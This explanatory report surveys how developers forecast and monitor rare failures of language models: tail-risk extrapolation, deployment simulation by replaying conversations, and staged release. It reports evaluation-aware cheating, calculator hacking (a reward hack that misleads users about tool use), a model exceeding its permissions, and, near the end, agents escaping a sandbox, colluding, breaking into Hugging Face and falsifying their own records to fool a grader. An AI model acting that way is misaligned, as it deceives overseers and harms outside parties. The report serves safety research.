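Some requests are much riskier than others, which a single failure rate doesn't show. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a particular unwanted behaviour when it answers that request once. This probability is often small but above zero because models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time.

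*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always picking the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

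If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure among them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer in a set of requests is unacceptable. If failures are independent, it equals one minus the product of each request's chance of getting an acceptable answer. For a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

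A few risky requests can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that 9,999 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure and one more has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 21%, but without that one request it would be only about 1%. To estimate the risk of a large release, a developer therefore has to estimate how likely the riskiest requests are to fail, although a small test probably contains none of them.

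### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way to do this. A tester first measures the elicitation probability p of every request in the test, then converts each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and fits probabilities of very different sizes onto a short scale. For example, a p of one in a million scores −2.6, one in a thousand scores −1.9, and one half scores 0.4.

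Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 requests, about one request in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. If S(ψ) is the share of all requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

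The last step extends the line to requests rarer than any in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Inverting the score then gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print log n − b in their final formula, but their previous line implies log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

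Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Between these two points, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a drop of one third. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −log p by another third:

| Number of requests | −log p for the riskiest | Forecast p for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
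| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. With the printed sign, the formula would give a forecast of 0.99 instead of 0.05 for 10,000 requests and would not reproduce the two points used to draw the line. The mistake is therefore probably only in the printed text.

A tester who ran each of 1,000 such requests once would probably see no failures, since the ten riskiest together have only about a 3% chance of producing one. But if the line holds for 100,000 requests, the riskiest 1% would produce about five failures. The chance of at least one would be over 99%, even though the worst single request fails only 13% of the time. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the aggregate risk could be high when no individual request was very risky.

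The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values tends towards one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the plot of log S is almost straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected this distribution by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink with more training, but they had no proof, so experiments are needed to check whether the line fits.

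### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

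The straight-line method had an average error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model) and so relies mostly on ordinary requests. These errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The two averages correspond to typical errors of about 50-fold and 250-fold.

The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 50-fold, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

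The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the straight-line method tended to overestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this partly to chance variation, which tends to make a line fitted to only ten points too steep and so raises the forecast.

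These results rely on a shortcut in which Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence containing the dangerous fact for each topic and calculated how likely the model was to produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it does not count other wordings of the same fact, and most of the probabilities were tiny.

They also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. In cases where every test request failed less than half the time but some later request failed more than half the time, the forecasts predicted the change 75% of the time. The probabilities were much higher than in the main experiment, which makes large proportional errors less likely, and the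 forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests. Still, this experiment is better evidence than the main one that the method can work on behaviour a developer would care about.

The method also worked for failures that no user wanted. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Both errors were higher, at 0.19 and 0.28, in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. A model's choice between two written options may also not predict what it does when it has real tools.

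### Better estimates for each request

Running every test request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, however it is worded, with less compute. They use importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events.

They first make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal pattern of activity that leads it to refuse. The copy gives harmful answers often, so a small sample contains plenty of them. A second model judges which answers are harmful. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

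estimate = average of (h × probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original was 10,000 times less likely than the copy to write each one. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000. In practice, the ratio varies between answers. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with large ratios dominate the average and make it unreliable, so the researchers search for a copy that is unsafe but otherwise similar.

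The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of producing an answer that rare.

The researchers could therefore measure how much the wording of a request affects the probability of harm. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewrites changed the probability by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test that includes only one wording of each request can miss most of the danger.

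This method improves the measurements used in a forecast, but it does not make the extrapolation more reliable. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewrites to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because rewrites of the same requests could appear in both parts and the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the straight-line forecast but did not test the combination.

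Importance sampling of this kind also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester of a closed model usually does not. The experiments covered small models and single exchanges, and the estimate is too low if the judge misses a harmful answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only the original model, so they don't need the unsafe copy. They repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event, but they too need the model's internal signals to choose those answers.

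The best estimator may depend on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. The older method seems preferable for catastrophic failures, although constant false alarms would draw testers away from real problems.

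### When real requests differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume in all their forecasts that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of request is equally common in both. Even then, a small test may by chance contain none of the most dangerous kind, and a line fitted to the ordinary requests gives no information about the dangerous ones. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, 0.32% of the requests were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a release with 891 requests has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

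Schwarzer and Niekum also used the forecast to estimate the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, this time using real messages labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by factors of 5 to 246. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, since the tests had only 44 messages and each factor comes from the release size at which that model's forecast did worst. But because the forecast underestimated the risk for every model, it is hard to trust Jones and colleagues' finding that it tends to err on the side of caution.

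The researchers propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic messages, the first attempts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Such training could also teach a model to fail in ways that the risk score does not measure, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original.

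Attackers make rare failures harder to estimate because they adapt to the model, whereas Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not. A real attacker who finds a wording that works can repeat it or post it online. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 requests succeeded 13% of the time. If 20 people each sent that request once, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

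Kaur shows that a perfect result on one distribution of requests, however large the test, puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless the tester can say how the two are related. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. They may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

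Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past usage or a small trial release. A developer can go further by replaying whole conversations through the new model, a method called deployment simulation. Past requests are probably a good guide to what people will keep doing, but they cannot include what people will try for the first time once a new model or tool makes it possible.

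## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

Developers judge a new model mainly by evaluations, which can be a poor guide to how it will behave once people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Evaluations cover only the uses somebody thought to test. Many consist of difficult or hostile requests, so their failure rates can be far from those in ordinary use. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The OpenAI researchers try to avoid all three problems by having the unreleased model answer messages that real users sent to an older one.

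### When models recognise a test

Most evaluations are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

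A model may notice these signs without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the test so often. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

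It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real work, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

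A newer model seems to react more strongly to being told that it is in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The study took a few days and used a single environment. The statement also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

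Anthropic's figures don't show how much a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. In 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. A developer therefore can't mark down a good test result by a fixed amount, because the error could go either way.

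### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, in software that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
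3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that an AI grader will use to detect each one. The share of answers with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that misbehaviour, and the company can consider it when deciding whether to release the model.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

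Suppose a tenant asked GPT-5.2 about a deposit, got an answer, and then asked for a letter to the landlord. If the sample includes the second request, GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange up to that point and writes the letter, so it is tested on this task even if nobody thought to test it.

Collecting more conversations widens the coverage, and a random sample contains each kind of request about as often as users send it. Replay also removes most signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, another model has written the earlier answers, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

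### How well the forecasts matched real use

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and misleading conduct, such as inventing tool results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, so it may underrepresent people with something to hide.

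OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts, which are real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared how well this test and the simulation predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

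Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. The simulation's lead came largely from a category where the older test had become too easy to show any difference. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

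Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
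|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result:

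score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of answers the graders checked and K is the number with the misbehaviour. Lower scores are better, and a forecast close to zero scores very badly if the behaviour is fairly common. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The forecast for made-up facts worsened its average the most, followed by the one for calculator hacking. Without the made-up facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, although nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

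The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts do is also fairly thin. The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April 2026, weeks after the release but before anyone had looked at the results. The original forecasts did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts narrowly did (p = 0.047), after the team corrected two errors it found once it knew the results. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is evidence of the team's honesty, but the team no longer treats the comparison as a confirmed prediction.

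### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. A user who asks for the total of several bills might get the right sum but be misled about how the model got it. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward.

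This habit was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers found in ChatGPT during the period. When they later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their audit detected it, so the method could have revealed it before release. Replay can therefore reveal a fault that is absent from the original conversations. But this is one retrospective success, and the behaviour was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

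For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. It instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much the change in conversations mattered. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since replaced it.

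The figure of 2.5 times applies to a period when people used ChatGPT in much the same way from one model to the next, so it does not show how far off a forecast would be after the release of a major new feature.

Rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more during that time than from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the largest changes. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts and other settings during these periods, so users' habits may explain only part of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should be more like those of the next few weeks. They checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against the second and third weeks after release. A forecast that was accurate for those two weeks could still be wrong a few months later.

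### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is much harder for agents because their answers depend on the world outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files will have changed by the time of the replay. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems would be dangerous because the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

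Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the result the command would probably have produced. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator and GPT-5.5 as the new agent.

When the simulator had no extra information, another model compared one real and one simulated continuation of each task and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was also a version of GPT-5.4, and a stronger model or an experienced programmer might still notice differences.

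When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The original record helps less when a new model takes a very different approach, because the simulator then has to invent more of the results. More capable models are presumably the most likely to take such approaches.

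### Tests by outsiders with public conversations

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists deployment simulation among the company's regular methods. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the research group spends six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

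Another method is to replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

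These results are better than one might expect from chats that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of their sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% were only a greeting. Even so, WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other categories. An outside auditor could thus learn a fair amount about a chatbot from WildChat, but very little about a coding agent.

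Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the chats to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the answers. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding serious misalignment through invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults such as overconfidence. This seems the more likely explanation, since a random sample of everyday chats should contain few chances for serious deception. The ranking also calls for caution because an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own products, although an older OpenAI judge produced nearly the same order.

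### What past conversations cannot show

Before looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a behaviour would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit might miss rarer behaviours because a random sample would contain few examples of them.

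The threshold depends on sample size. With 200,000 conversations, about the number the researchers had from GPT-5.2, the same rule gives 10 in 100,000. Known misbehaviour is easier to count because the grader knows what to look for, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Extreme-value forecasts could also extend the estimates to rarer failures. Both approaches still need past requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

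Past conversations may include no requests that use a new feature. For example, if an assistant has never had a memory, its old conversations contain no saved notes, so replaying them won't show it revealing one spouse's secret to the other.

Users were asking Grok to undress people months before xAI added the image-edit button, so replaying those requests could have shown how often it complied. Replay could not have predicted that the number of images would rise fourteenfold within days. Deployment simulation estimates the share of answers that go wrong, but the harm also depends on how many people ask.

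Some failures become visible only in the user's next message. Monitoring after release can use that message, but a replay ends with the new model's answer. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes a user who made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, and the mistake became clear when the user ran the program and complained that all the data had gone. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

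Williams and colleagues found that continuing conversations for several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may be true for most of their categories, but a harm that builds up gradually, such as dependence on a chatbot, may take many answers from the same model to appear. Even in a long replayed conversation, the old model wrote every answer except the last.

### Invented customers at Nubank

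The Brazilian digital bank Nubank avoids some of these limits by simulating the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests the agents that help people with their cards. One model plays a customer with a goal and a manner of speaking, and responds to the agent's answers. The simulator also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, so a test can't block or reissue a real card. A conversation can therefore run to the end, and the team can write scenarios for a tool that no customer has used yet.

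Simulated conversations are less realistic than real ones, and the simulated customers wrote far too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Seven experts read 100 transcripts without being told the source and identified it correctly for 77.

Nubank mainly needs the simulation to show which version of an agent is better, and imperfect simulated customers may be good enough for that. The simulation ranked four versions that the bank had already deployed in the right order, except that it swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions this is weak evidence, because unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight.

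Results with real customers are more encouraging. The team used simulation to choose among five versions of a new card agent. In a live test, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent, and customer satisfaction rose sharply. The new agent also handled a wider range of requests, so the improvement wasn't due to simulation alone. In a later round, the team tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. In simulation, this model had failed 35% of the checks on how it looked up information, compared with 2% for the model already in use, so the team revised the prompt to reduce these failures before customers used the new agent. The new agent then raised the share of sessions without human help by another 8.8 points.

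The live tests compared only the chosen versions with the existing agents, so they do not show whether the rejected versions would have done worse. The simulation also does not test the bank's real systems, so an agent could pass every test and still fail when a real address change arrives late or does not save. The invented customers do only what the simulator's instructions and examples lead them to do, so the test will miss any use that the bank does not anticipate and the model playing the customer does not generate.

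## Limited release, monitoring and incident reports

Replayed conversations can't show what people will do with a feature they have never had, so a developer eventually has to let somebody use it. In a staged release, a small group gets access first and the developer watches how the system behaves. If something goes wrong, the developer pauses access or returns everyone to the previous version (a rollback). Staff then write a test based on the failure, and the repaired system has to pass it before more people get access.

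A small release helps only if the developer watches for the right thing. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but it measured whether they liked the answers. They did, so the results didn't reveal the sycophancy.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited, monitored use inside the company of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its permissions. The existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access.

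Many of the usual safeguards judged one action at a time. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, much as attackers can split a crime into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the entire record of a task. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who lets it continue if the alarm was false. The company also turned failures it had seen into new tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to do this better.

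OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Limited use clearly revealed failures here that the tests had missed. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker. OpenAI gave no detection rates and tried the safeguards on the same tasks where the model had already gone wrong. One of the missed actions did no damage only because a command timed out, so its low severity was partly luck. The repairs also came too late to stop the model from making one result public without permission. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other people had already seen it and built on it.

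### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators linked a break-in at Hugging Face, the site where people share AI models, to OpenAI's own agents.

The agents had been taking a security test in which they had to exploit faults in software. OpenAI meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions, left messages for one another on an internal service, and searched other companies' systems for ways to pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

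| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and security staff begin repairs |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, agents find new ways to reach the internet and one another |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain credentials for Hugging Face and break in |
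| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

The leaders who dealt with the outage either did not know what the other team had seen in May or did not understand what it meant. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. Hugging Face then told the public about the intrusion three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

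METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

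The agents believed that a grader would read their records to see how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found the answers.

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found small changes of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents seem to have been targeting an automatic scorer rather than people, but the changes could also mislead anyone who uses the same records to monitor agents.

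The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether a company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

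OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight before it reviewed the incident.

The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because they were meant to find out what the models could do. When the company later added ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The models were therefore probably more dangerous in OpenAI's test than they would have been in its product. A staged release that starts with the first customers would have started too late to prevent this harm.

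OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" but the models' ability had changed. The damage disclosed so far was limited.

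### How companies monitor use

Once a product has millions of users, staff can read only a tiny share of the conversations. Companies rely mostly on classifiers, which score messages for signs of a particular kind of misuse. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

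When misuse is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of these and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. A company that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 42 innocent users for each guilty one.

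A slower, more capable model can check the flagged conversations. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, about 86 real cases and 40 false alarms remain, few enough for people to review. Each stage misses some real cases. OpenAI's related method, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

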